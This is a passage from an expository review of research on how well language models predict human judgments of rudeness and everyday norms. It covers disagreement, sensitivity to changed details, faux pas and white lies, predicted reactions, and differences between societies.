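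### What an average hides

Suppose ten people rate two scenes at a family dinner. The numbers are invented.

| Scene | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing a dog | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Doing a jigsaw puzzle | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A model that answers 4.5 for both scenes gets a perfect score, but a guest also needs to know whether people will disagree. Half the table will think she is rude if she brings the dog, whereas everyone will find it slightly odd if she starts a jigsaw puzzle, and probably nobody will be offended. "People find it moderately inappropriate" would be a poor description of the scene with the dog, since nobody there holds that opinion.

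Real opinions can be almost this divided. The largest standard error in the 555-scene survey was 0.53, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. It was about 0.25 for the scenes people agreed on most. Ambiguity may explain some of the division. For example, the average rating for reading in church was 6.43, but that describes neither scene if some participants pictured a hymn book and others a thriller.

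Models can estimate how much people disagree, but they generally do it better when asked about it directly. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 144 short moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). A common method is to ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat its replies as a survey. This worked badly, and earlier studies had found that such replies vary much less than people's do. Researchers generally got closer to the real distribution by asking the model what share of people would choose each rating, or how widely the ratings would spread.

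Even then, the models predicted disagreement much less accurately than averages. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, but its estimates of the spread had a correlation of only 0.53 with the actual spread. Squaring these correlations shows that GPT-5 accounted for about 94% of the variation in average ratings and about 28% of the variation in spread. GPT-5 reported less confidence on scenarios that divided people, but its confidence had almost no relation to the size of its errors, so users can't rely on it to tell them when a particular rating is inaccurate.

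Predicting what one person thinks is even harder. Dillion and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence (urban or rural) of real participants in an international survey about family life. They asked it to answer as each person would, and its answers correlated at only 0.28 with the real ones. People may disagree more about family roles than about manners, and newer models may do better. Still, someone who asks a chatbot whether her mother-in-law will be offended needs a prediction about one person, and the high scores for predicting averages are little evidence of how accurate that prediction will be.

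### Had the models seen the answers?

High scores would be weaker evidence that the models can infer norms if they had read the survey results in training. Strimling and colleagues' participants gave their ratings more than two years before the researchers tested the models. The psychologists Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard also published ratings of behaviours in different situations in 1974, and the newer survey copies their method. Outsiders can't search the training text to check whether it includes either set of ratings.

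The models' mistakes make it unlikely that they simply copied the survey ratings. A model that had memorised them wouldn't rate reading in church 2.73 when the survey average was 6.43. The 1974 ratings would also be a dated guide, as *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports. More probably, the models were trained on a great deal of text about how people behave on buses and at interviews, and the test is meant to measure the knowledge they gained from it.

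To check more directly whether familiar wording explains the agreement, Dillion and colleagues rewrote 72 scenarios from earlier studies, changing, for example, the harm done or the person's intention. For the four models they tested, correlations with people's average ratings were 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Familiar wording may therefore have helped a little, but it can't explain most of the agreement.

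Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, are much more sceptical. They argue that models respond to new wording as they would to similar wording in their training text, even if the meaning is different. To test this, they changed a few words, or just one letter, in 30 scenarios from earlier studies. In "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", for example, they changed "shame" to "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

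Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the altered sentences are bizarre, such as one in which someone closes the elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. People found these sentences more confusing than ordinary scenarios and disagreed more about them, so their average rating is an unreliable standard. Models were about 1.1 points less accurate on the altered sentences than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion and disagreement shrank the gap to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs of sentences, the true gap could still be as large as one point.

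The objection also doesn't fit every example. One original scenario describes someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the altered version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. That is easy to picture, and people's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

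## Does the verdict change when a detail or an intention changes?

A test containing only the original sentence would have missed GPT-4o-mini's mistake about paying off debts before feeding one's children, because people approved of the original act too. To find out whether a model's verdicts depend on the facts, researchers have to change a fact and check whether the verdict changes.

### One fact at a time

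A new fact can overturn a defeasible verdict, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Each row below changes one thing in the story of the guest who leaves a dinner for eight after the main course without saying goodbye.

| New fact | Effect on "that was rude" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The host was in the middle of a toast to her | Strengthens it | Leaving at that moment is a more pointed slight |
| The host had told her how much her last silent exit hurt | Strengthens it | She knew the host would mind |
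| She thought the host had already gone to bed | Weakens it | She meant no slight to the host, though she could have said goodbye to the others |
| It was a party for eighty, not a dinner for eight | Weakens it a lot | Hardly anyone would notice or expect a goodbye |
| She had agreed with the host beforehand to slip out at nine | Overturns it | The host expected it |
| The host had just mocked her in front of everyone | Unclear | It may be a snub that the host deserved |
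| It was raining | None | Rain has nothing to do with respect |

Most of these facts matter because they change whether the exit shows a lack of respect, which is the condition in Foot's argument. The mockery is harder to classify, because some people would call the exit rude but deserved, while others would say the host had lost any claim to a goodbye. A test that accepts only "rude" or "not rude" can't record "rude but deserved".

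One fact can also cancel the effect of another. If the guest had arranged to leave at nine because she needed an early night, but then went to a party upstairs, the arrangement would no longer excuse her.

Pairs of descriptions that differ in one fact make a strict test. Suppose each pair describes one act that is rude and one that isn't. A model that calls everything rude gets half the descriptions right but no complete pair. A model that is right 90% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, gets about 81% of the pairs right. Delphi's bears and balls were informal examples of this method. A good test also needs added facts that shouldn't change the verdict, like the rain, because otherwise a model that changed its verdict whenever a description got longer would seem sensitive to the facts that matter.

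### "Especially if" and "unless"

*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) calls a new fact a strengthener if it makes a person think a conclusion is more likely to be true, and a weakener if it makes them think it is less likely. The researchers took everyday norms from Social Chemistry, later the main source of Delphi's training data, and asked online workers to continue each one with "especially if" and "unless". One norm was that it is good to respect your parents, which is weaker if they are abusive and stronger if they want what's right for you.

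They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to tell the two kinds of fact apart. It was right 86.2% of the time on social norms, compared with 87.6% for people. But a version that saw only the new fact, without the norm, still scored 71.6%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 51.6%. Facts about abuse or poverty presumably weaken most norms that people write down, so a model can often guess a fact's effect without considering the norm. Writing a suitable new fact was harder than classifying one, and the best models managed it up to 68% of the time.

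*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) made guessing harder by keeping the rule fixed and varying the reason for breaking it. Its test, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short stories about three rules: don't jump the queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a certain summer camp. The stories vary in who gains, who is harmed and whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule. 5% of people thought someone whose flight leaves in three hours may jump the queue, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first.

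The researchers invented the pool rule, so neither people nor models could know its exceptions from experience. In some stories the camp wants to protect artwork from splashes, and in others it wants to spare the children in the art tent from noise. One small girl makes a big splash but no loud sound. When the rule was meant to protect the art, 32% of people said she could jump. Her quietness would be a much better excuse if the rule were meant to prevent noise, so a model has to work out the rule's purpose to tell whether her quietness matters.

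The researchers prompted InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to reason through several steps based on a psychological theory of how people make exceptions. This method beat seven existing models by 6.2% on F1, a score that falls when a model wrongly allows an exception or misses one. All of these models are long out of date, but the stories would still be a good test.

### Which fact to ask for

A user describing a dinner rarely knows which details matter. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that gives Delphi's first verdict and then generates a question about a missing fact that could change it. For example, the verdict on offering someone a cup of coffee could depend on whether that person is a colleague or a toddler.

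During training, one model proposes a question and a second model makes up two answers, one that supports the first verdict and one that undermines it. For each answer, Delphi then estimates the probability that the act is bad, OK or good. The question gets a high reward if the two sets of probabilities are far apart.

| Question | Imagined answer | Bad | OK | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A toddler | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
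| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| When did you offer it? | In the afternoon | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The reward is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, it equals

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where the sums run over bad, OK and good. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. "Who" scores about 0.58 here and "when" about 0.002, so the system learns to ask who.

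Human raters found more of ClarifyDelphi's questions relevant and informative than those of the rival methods. There is seldom one right question, though. When five people each wrote a question about the same situation, two of them asked exactly the same question in only 10% of cases. Among questions whose answers could shift the verdict in either direction, the most common began with "why". In the dinner example, a chatbot could learn most of what it needs by asking why the guest left.

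### How far newer models move

Schröder and colleagues measured how much ratings changed across their 30 altered scenarios, including the one about debts. On a scale from −4 to 4, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Meta's Llama 3.1. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to people, at 1.25.

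Dillion and colleagues' complaint that many of the alterations are bizarre is fair, but several other pairs are quite ordinary:

| Original act | Altered act | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner | Looks for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigns to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
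| Tells a shop owner she gave him too much change | Too little change | 2.85 → 1.32 | 3.85 → 3.78 |
| Copies a classmate's exam answers | Copies a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

The model seems to have missed the change in meaning in the first three pairs, but not in the last, where its verdict changed more than people's did. Schröder and colleagues didn't test newer models. Dillion and colleagues found closer agreement on their own rewritten scenarios, but a high correlation across scenarios doesn't show whether a model's verdict changed by the right amount within each pair.

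Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how editing a dilemma changed the answers of 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each dilemma set a moral rule against a reason to break it, as when the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. They edited each dilemma in up to three ways. One edit spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with, for example, "your family". They gave each version to each model 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options, and compared how often the model chose to break the rule with and without the edit.

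Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people who answered 20 of the dilemmas also moved that way. They moved most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3). Most of the models, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead moved most when the benefits were spelled out.

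Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't always shift their answers as people did when a detail changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's preference on half the dilemmas, but when family replaced strangers, its shifts had a correlation of only 0.09 with theirs. OpenHermes, a small older model, matched people on 35% of the dilemmas, yet its shifts had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs when the suffering was made vivid. These correlations are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas.

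Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models changed their judgments less than older ones. This may not be a fault, because only the edit about family changes who is involved. The other two mostly emphasise what the story already implied, so a careful judge might ignore them. The researchers didn't include irrelevant edits for comparison. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding an irrelevant detail, such as unusually warm weather, changed about 8% of verdicts on personal conflicts, so extra text may have some effect whatever its content.

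Sauter and Schirmer could also control how much one model's answers shifted. They recorded the internal values of a small version of Llama 3.1 as it read each dilemma before and after an edit, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's internal values made its answers shift further, and subtracting it could cancel the shift, though scores on other tests fell by 1 to 3 points. A developer may therefore be able to adjust how much a detail such as family ties affects a model's verdicts, but would first have to decide how much it should. The dilemmas are also much graver than ordinary rudeness, and people may make exceptions to manners more readily than to rules against killing.

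### The same story in pictures

In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) compared written stories with comic strips. They used five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each story had six variants. In two, someone kept the norm and was either praised or not. In three, someone broke it and was met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolded both the offender and the people who had said nothing.

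Five models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone broke it. They averaged 95% on text and 84% on pictures. GPT-4o scored highest (98.75% and 92.5%) and Llama 4 Maverick lowest (92% and 77%). The other models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. All five did worst on the variant in which people were scolded for staying silent, which involves a norm about enforcing norms.

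GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the stories and drawn the comics, but it also came first on a small set of comics drawn by another program. Some of the errors probably came from the drawings, since praise is hard to show in a picture and one strip could equally have been about politeness. The test also covered some of the best-known norms, and none of the variants gave the offender an excuse. It shows that models can usually recognize that someone has jumped a queue, in words or in pictures, but not whether they can recognize a good reason for doing so. It included none of the 2026 models.

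### Did she know?

What a person knew can matter as much as what she did. A person commits a faux pas when she says or does something that offends someone without knowing or intending it. In one story from the Faux Pas Recognition Test, which psychologists developed for people who may struggle with such situations, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and has told her friend Sarah to keep it secret. Helen is visiting Sarah when coffee spills on Sarah's new dress, and Sarah says she was going to wear it to Helen's party.

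Sarah was careless, but few people would call her rude. If she had remembered the secret and wanted to spoil the surprise, the same words would have been spiteful. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to infer what Sarah was thinking, which is not in the story.

The test has ten stories with a faux pas and ten without. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, used a German version and an English equivalent with six scored questions:

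1. Did anyone say something awkward or something they shouldn't have said?
2. Who said it?
3. Why was it awkward?
4. Why did the speaker say it?
5. Did Sarah remember that the party was a surprise?
6. How did Helen feel?

Two further questions, such as what got spilled on the dress, check that the reader followed the story.

Holl-Etten and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shapira and colleagues (2023) wrote new stories modelled on the children's version of the test. Strachan and colleagues (2024) focused on whether the speaker knew or remembered what made the remark offensive, and the correct answer was always no.

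| Study | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | 73% | 74% | – |
| Strachan and colleagues | Below 50% | About 60% | About 90% |
| Holl-Etten and colleagues (English) | 84% | 92% | 95% |

In tests by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 often identified a remark as possibly offensive but did not conclude that the speaker hadn't known what made it so. The researchers attributed this to a "hyperconservative approach", in which the model avoids committing to a conclusion, rather than to an inability to draw the inference. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because GPT-4's score rose only slightly when they gave credit for answers that mentioned the right conclusion without committing to it. Many of its answers may have been only that the story didn't give enough information to tell.

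Holl-Etten and colleagues told the models to choose the single most likely answer and to take the characters' perspective, which probably helps explain the higher scores. They scored hedging separately from correctness. GPT-4 used words such as "maybe" in about 36% of its answers in English and 42% in German, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5 in English. The researchers see this hedging as a drawback for autistic users who want clear guidance. But "she probably forgot" seems a better answer than "she forgot", since that isn't stated in the story. An answer is unhelpful when it lists several possibilities without choosing between them.

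Their January 2026 paper uses answers collected in November 2023, and none of the three studies covers a current model. The original stories had also been in print for decades, so they may have been in the models' training data. That might be one reason GPT-4 did worse on Shapira and colleagues' new stories, although the questions and prompts differed too.

The same study included a test closer to rudeness, the Social Stories Questionnaire, which asks whether a conversation contains a remark that could upset someone, and which remark it is. In one story, a woman greets a friend after five years by saying that the friend's face has more lines than she remembers. Half of the upsetting remarks were deliberately subtle. GPT-4 found 63% of the remarks in English, compared with 70% for women and 60% for men in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 found 20%.

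### Lies told out of kindness

A bored guest may falsely say "I have an early start" so that she can leave without hurting the host. To recognize her tact, someone has to notice both that the excuse is false and that she is trying to spare the host's feelings. Someone who notices only that it is false may call her dishonest.

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can follow white lies in 100 conversations, which GPT-4o wrote from stories the researchers had planned. Characters come and go, so some know both the truth and the reason for the lie, others know only the truth, and the person being lied to knows neither. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, two DeepSeek models, Llama 3.3 and two Qwen models.

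People scored above 85% on every kind of question, though only 12 took part. No model reached 50% when it had to recognise both that a statement was false and that the motive was kind. Models designed to reason at length before answering did not consistently do better than other models, and OpenAI's reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o.

The models relied heavily on explicit contradictions. DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered whether the statement was true 79% of the time when the conversation stated a truth that contradicted the lie, but only 35% of the time when it had to infer the lie from the speaker's reasons. It identified the right motive 75% of the time when choosing from a list and only about 30% of the time when it had to supply the motive itself, so the list evidently helped it considerably.

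The results also depend on the kind of story. Models did well with familiar falsehoods, such as telling a child that Santa is real. In one of Holl-Etten and colleagues' shorter stories, a man tells a bride he is sure she'll be happy, although he expects the marriage to fail. GPT-4 earned full marks for explaining that kind of lie in German, but only 65% in English. The newest models Liu and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

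A model's verdict can also resemble people's even when the model misreads the motive. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with people on cases in which someone discloses information. The models broadly reproduced people's overall judgements, but they judged the disclosure to be kinder and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, attributing a competitive motive to the person also affected the judgement of their character less than it did in people. So a new fact about motive might change a model's verdict too little, even if its first verdict was right.

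### Who minds, and what they do about it

Foot holds that whether an act is rude depends on whether behaviour of that kind causes offence. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can predict how people react. Its dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday norm violations from Social Chemistry, such as wearing a friend's underwear. For each violation, several of the 871 human raters said how the offender and various observers would feel, and what the observers would do and should do.

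The raters expected the following reactions:

| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Close friend or relative | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

Strangers were the least likely to act but the most likely to feel anger, contempt or disgust. These emotions made up 65% of the reactions expected of strangers, compared with 47% for close friends and relatives. So a loud phone call on a bus may offend people even if nobody complains.

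Rai and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, along with three smaller models with public weights, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3. All six predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did, although GPT-OSS and the three larger models did shift towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The three larger models also overestimated contempt from acquaintances and strangers by up to 18%.

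This harshness seems to come from overestimating what others will do about an act, not simply from judging the act more severely. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated how wrong and inappropriate the acts were much as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 was more lenient. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains more outrage than everyday restraint, which is plausible because few people write about the times they let something go.

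The models also erred in different ways. When Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that strangers would react, it was right 80% of the time, but it missed 27% of the cases in which people expected a reaction. Llama 4 Scout missed only 4% of those cases, but when it predicted a reaction, it was right 69% of the time. A user who asks whether she has offended someone would get more false reassurance from Claude and more false alarms from Llama.

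The human answers are predictions too, and people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If the raters did so here, the models' answers are even further from how people actually react. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately, and the study covers only American norms and one wording of the question. The three larger models were the latest of their kind when tested, but their developers have since released newer ones.

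Nearly all the scenes in NormReact describe acts that someone had already condemned, and people rated 78% of them inappropriate. NormReact therefore can't show how often models predict offence at something harmless, such as a guest leaving an eighty-person party without saying goodbye. Testing that would require pairs of scenes that differ in one fact, which makes the act offensive in one scene and harmless in the other.

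## Do models know how verdicts differ between societies?

A verdict can also depend on where the act happened. For example, a quick goodbye at the door is not enough in an Akan household. A model that closely predicts Americans' ratings might also reflect how customs differ around the world, or it might predict much the same verdicts everywhere. To find out, researchers need verdicts on the same acts from many societies.

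### How much people's verdicts differ

The Global Study of Everyday Norms surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. It combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, singing and using a mobile phone, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview, to make 150 scenes. Each participant rated some of the scenes on a six-step scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

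*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Judging by figures that Eriksson and colleagues later published, a society's average rating of a scene was typically about half a point from the average of all societies, on a scale five points wide. The study did not measure some sensitive differences because, to satisfy local ethics committees, in Saudi Arabia the researchers left out the questions about kissing, and in Kuwait those about kissing and flirting.

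People in different societies also largely agreed about what might be wrong with an act. When participants named the main problem with a scene, they generally said that kissing in a job interview was vulgar, that laughing out loud in a library was inconsiderate, and that reading a newspaper at the movies made no sense. When the researchers split the societies into two halves by their moral values, scenes that seemed inconsiderate to people in one half nearly always seemed so to people in the other, with a correlation of 0.92.

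According to the researchers, societies differ mainly in how much these problems matter to them. They measured this with dilemmas, such as having to choose between causing someone pain and being disloyal to one's family. Societies scored higher the more their people put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Among the 71 societies in the main analysis, Sweden scored highest and Ethiopia lowest. High-scoring societies were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour such as kissing in public, but the difference was smaller for inconsiderate behaviour such as disturbing others. Rudeness is closer to disturbing others than to kissing, so a model that assumed traditional societies were equally strict about everything would tend to exaggerate how much societies differ over rudeness.

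The participants weren't a cross-section of their societies. Eriksson and colleagues recruited them through email, social media and survey companies. At least 55% were students, and the average age was about 27. Older people may well judge a phone call in a restaurant differently. The researchers point out that the samples match nationally representative surveys fairly well on some other questions, with correlations across societies of 0.85 for belief in God and 0.73 for acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. They add that the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, but this is only weakly reassuring because students made up most of those samples. The survey also provides little evidence about hosts and guests, since the party is the only one of the ten situations that usually has a host.

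### The size and the pattern of the differences

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ, which societies are stricter, or both. Suppose people in three societies rate singing on a bus, and three models estimate each society's average rating. All the numbers are invented.

| | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | −1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
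| Model C | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Model D | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Model E | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 |

Compression is the spread of a model's estimates across societies, measured by their standard deviation, divided by the spread in the survey. A figure below 1 means that the model underestimates the differences. Model C ranks the societies correctly but makes them look much too similar. Multiplying its estimates by 2.5 would make them match the survey exactly. Model D has the right amount of variation but wrongly rates Society 2 as the strictest, and multiplying its estimates would not correct the order. Model E makes both mistakes.

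### What four models estimated

Eriksson and colleagues asked models to estimate the average rating of every scene in every society, five times each. They tested GPT-5 first and noticed that it underestimated the differences between societies. Before testing three newer models, they publicly registered a prediction that those models would do the same, and all three did.

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents beaten |
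|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and their answers only weakly reflected which societies were stricter. Some of the mismatch comes from chance variation in the survey and in the models' answers. Correcting for it raises the ratio of estimated to measured differences to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40. These correlations are still low, since even perfect knowledge of each society would have given a correlation of about 0.90 with the survey.

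The correlations within a society are much higher because easy cases count towards them. The last column gives the share of participants whose own ratings were further from their society's average than the model's estimates were. These figures are averages over 90 societies, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the share was 4% in one society and 99% in another. In the American study by Strimling and colleagues, every model did better than nearly all participants.

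The models understated the differences between countries, although they didn't avoid strong ratings in general. Within a typical society, they exaggerated the difference between good and bad acts, spreading their ratings across the scenes 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did.

It is tempting to think that a developer could simply stretch the estimates to the right size. A rough calculation suggests that this would make them worse. Suppose a model knows the average rating of a scene across all societies. If *c* is its compression and *r* its correlation across societies, its squared error, compared with giving every society the same average rating, is

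1 + *c*² − 2*rc*.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this comes to about 0.91, so its knowledge of particular societies removes only about 9% of the squared error. For the other three models, the figure is between 0.98 and 1.00, so they would have done about as well by ignoring the society. Stretching Gemini's estimates until *c* was 1 would raise its figure to 1.34, which is worse than ignoring the society. A forecaster who is unsure which societies are stricter is therefore right to keep her estimates close together. The calculation uses averages over 150 scenes that differ a lot from one another, but it suggests that the weak pattern is the more serious problem.

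### Better on kissing than on talking

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. The average correlation between GPT-5's estimates and people's ratings across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking.

Eriksson and colleagues found that the models did better on scenes that people considered vulgar, even after controlling for how much societies differed over each scene (partial correlations of 0.43 to 0.49). The models had no clear advantage on scenes that people considered inconsiderate (−0.12 to 0.14). This is discouraging for anyone who wants to know what counts as rude abroad, because inconsiderateness is the closest of the survey's concerns to rudeness.

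The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about vulgarity than about inconsiderateness. A travel guide may well warn visitors against kissing in public, but it is less likely to mention how people feel about a conversation on the bus. There is another possible reason in the survey results. The situation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how vulgar people find a behaviour, compared with 60% for how inconsiderate they find it. Someone who knows that a society disapproves of public kissing can therefore apply this in the park, on the pavement and at the movies, but would have to learn separately whether talking bothers people in the library or on the bus.

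With only 15 behaviours, it is hard to be sure that vulgarity itself makes the difference. Kissing, flirting and swearing scored far higher for vulgarity than the rest, and they may have something else in common. But the result for GPT-5 held whichever one behaviour the researchers left out.

### Asking in the local language

Participants took the survey in their own languages, while the models received their questions in English. For 16 societies and 30 scenes, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in a language used in each society's survey. The average correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. The models' estimates also varied more, which removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation.

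More variation between societies isn't always more accurate, though. The researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in English and then about each country in its own language. The switch made Claude Opus 4.6's estimates differ more between countries, nearly doubling its compression figure from 0.41 to 0.80, but the share of the surveyed differences that they recovered hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. GPT-5.4's share seemed to improve, from 0.21 to 0.36, although with so few societies that gain could be due to chance.

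Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain differences in their ratings. None of the four models recovered the measured difference between the two countries. On a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, they scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. The comparison put the models at some disadvantage because it couldn't include kissing, the behaviour on which they generally did best.

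A similar problem appears with more serious questions. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with large international surveys. The model's answers varied with the language, but they didn't reproduce the moral differences the surveys found between countries. On personal and bioethical matters, its answers clustered around values typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

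### The society a model assumes

People who ask a chatbot whether a friend was rude often don't say where they live. To see what models assume in such cases, Eriksson and colleagues had them rate the 150 scenes without naming a society, then compared the ratings with the estimates for named societies. The closest match was the United States for three of the models. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, with the United States a close second.

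The default ratings were less close to Americans' actual ratings. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely people's ratings matched a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. So a user in Accra who doesn't name a country will probably get a verdict close to the model's prediction of what Americans would say, and real Americans might not agree with it either.

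Naming the country is an easy remedy, but the low correlations limit how much it can help. For a case set in an Akan household, stating the custom itself would be more useful.

### Manners and values outside the West

In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) measured how telling a model the local custom affects its verdicts. They used GPT-4 to turn advice from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to other countries' customs, into 2,633 short situations from 75 countries. The situations cover eating, visiting, giving gifts and basic etiquette. In one set in Egypt, Michael eagerly empties his plate at a friend's dinner to show how much he liked the food. The correct answer is that his behaviour was unacceptable, because the guide says Egyptians leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation.

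The situations don't mention a country. Each version of the test gives the model either the rule, the country, or the country and a general value, such as respect for the host's efforts. When given the rule, the best models were right less than 82% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. When given only the country and the value, the models were right less than 60% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people, though that human figure comes from only three graduate students and 36 situations.

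The drop suggests that the models often didn't know the custom or didn't think of it. But ignorance of customs can't explain all their mistakes, because they also made many when they had the rule. Some of those mistakes may be due to how the test labels each situation as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. For example, when Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who turns up unexpectedly, the correct label is neutral because the rule supplied is about complimenting food, but most people would say that what Alex did was fine. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better when they have the rule.

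Rao and colleagues found that larger models did better, but improved more for English-speaking and European countries than for African and Islamic ones. Eriksson and colleagues also found smaller errors for more developed societies, but they are cautious about the reason. In less developed societies, people's average ratings of the scenes tended to be closer together, so the models' exaggeration of the contrast between scenes led to larger errors. Once the researchers accounted for this narrower spread and for how unusual each society's norms were, most of the link with development disappeared. The models also captured somewhat more of what was distinctive about Asian societies than about Western ones.

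Models also have trouble estimating people's general moral values. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail et al., PNAS, March 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 90,802 people in 48 countries. Participants had answered questions about six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The models estimated how an average person in each country would answer.

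Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* that the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of people outside the West.

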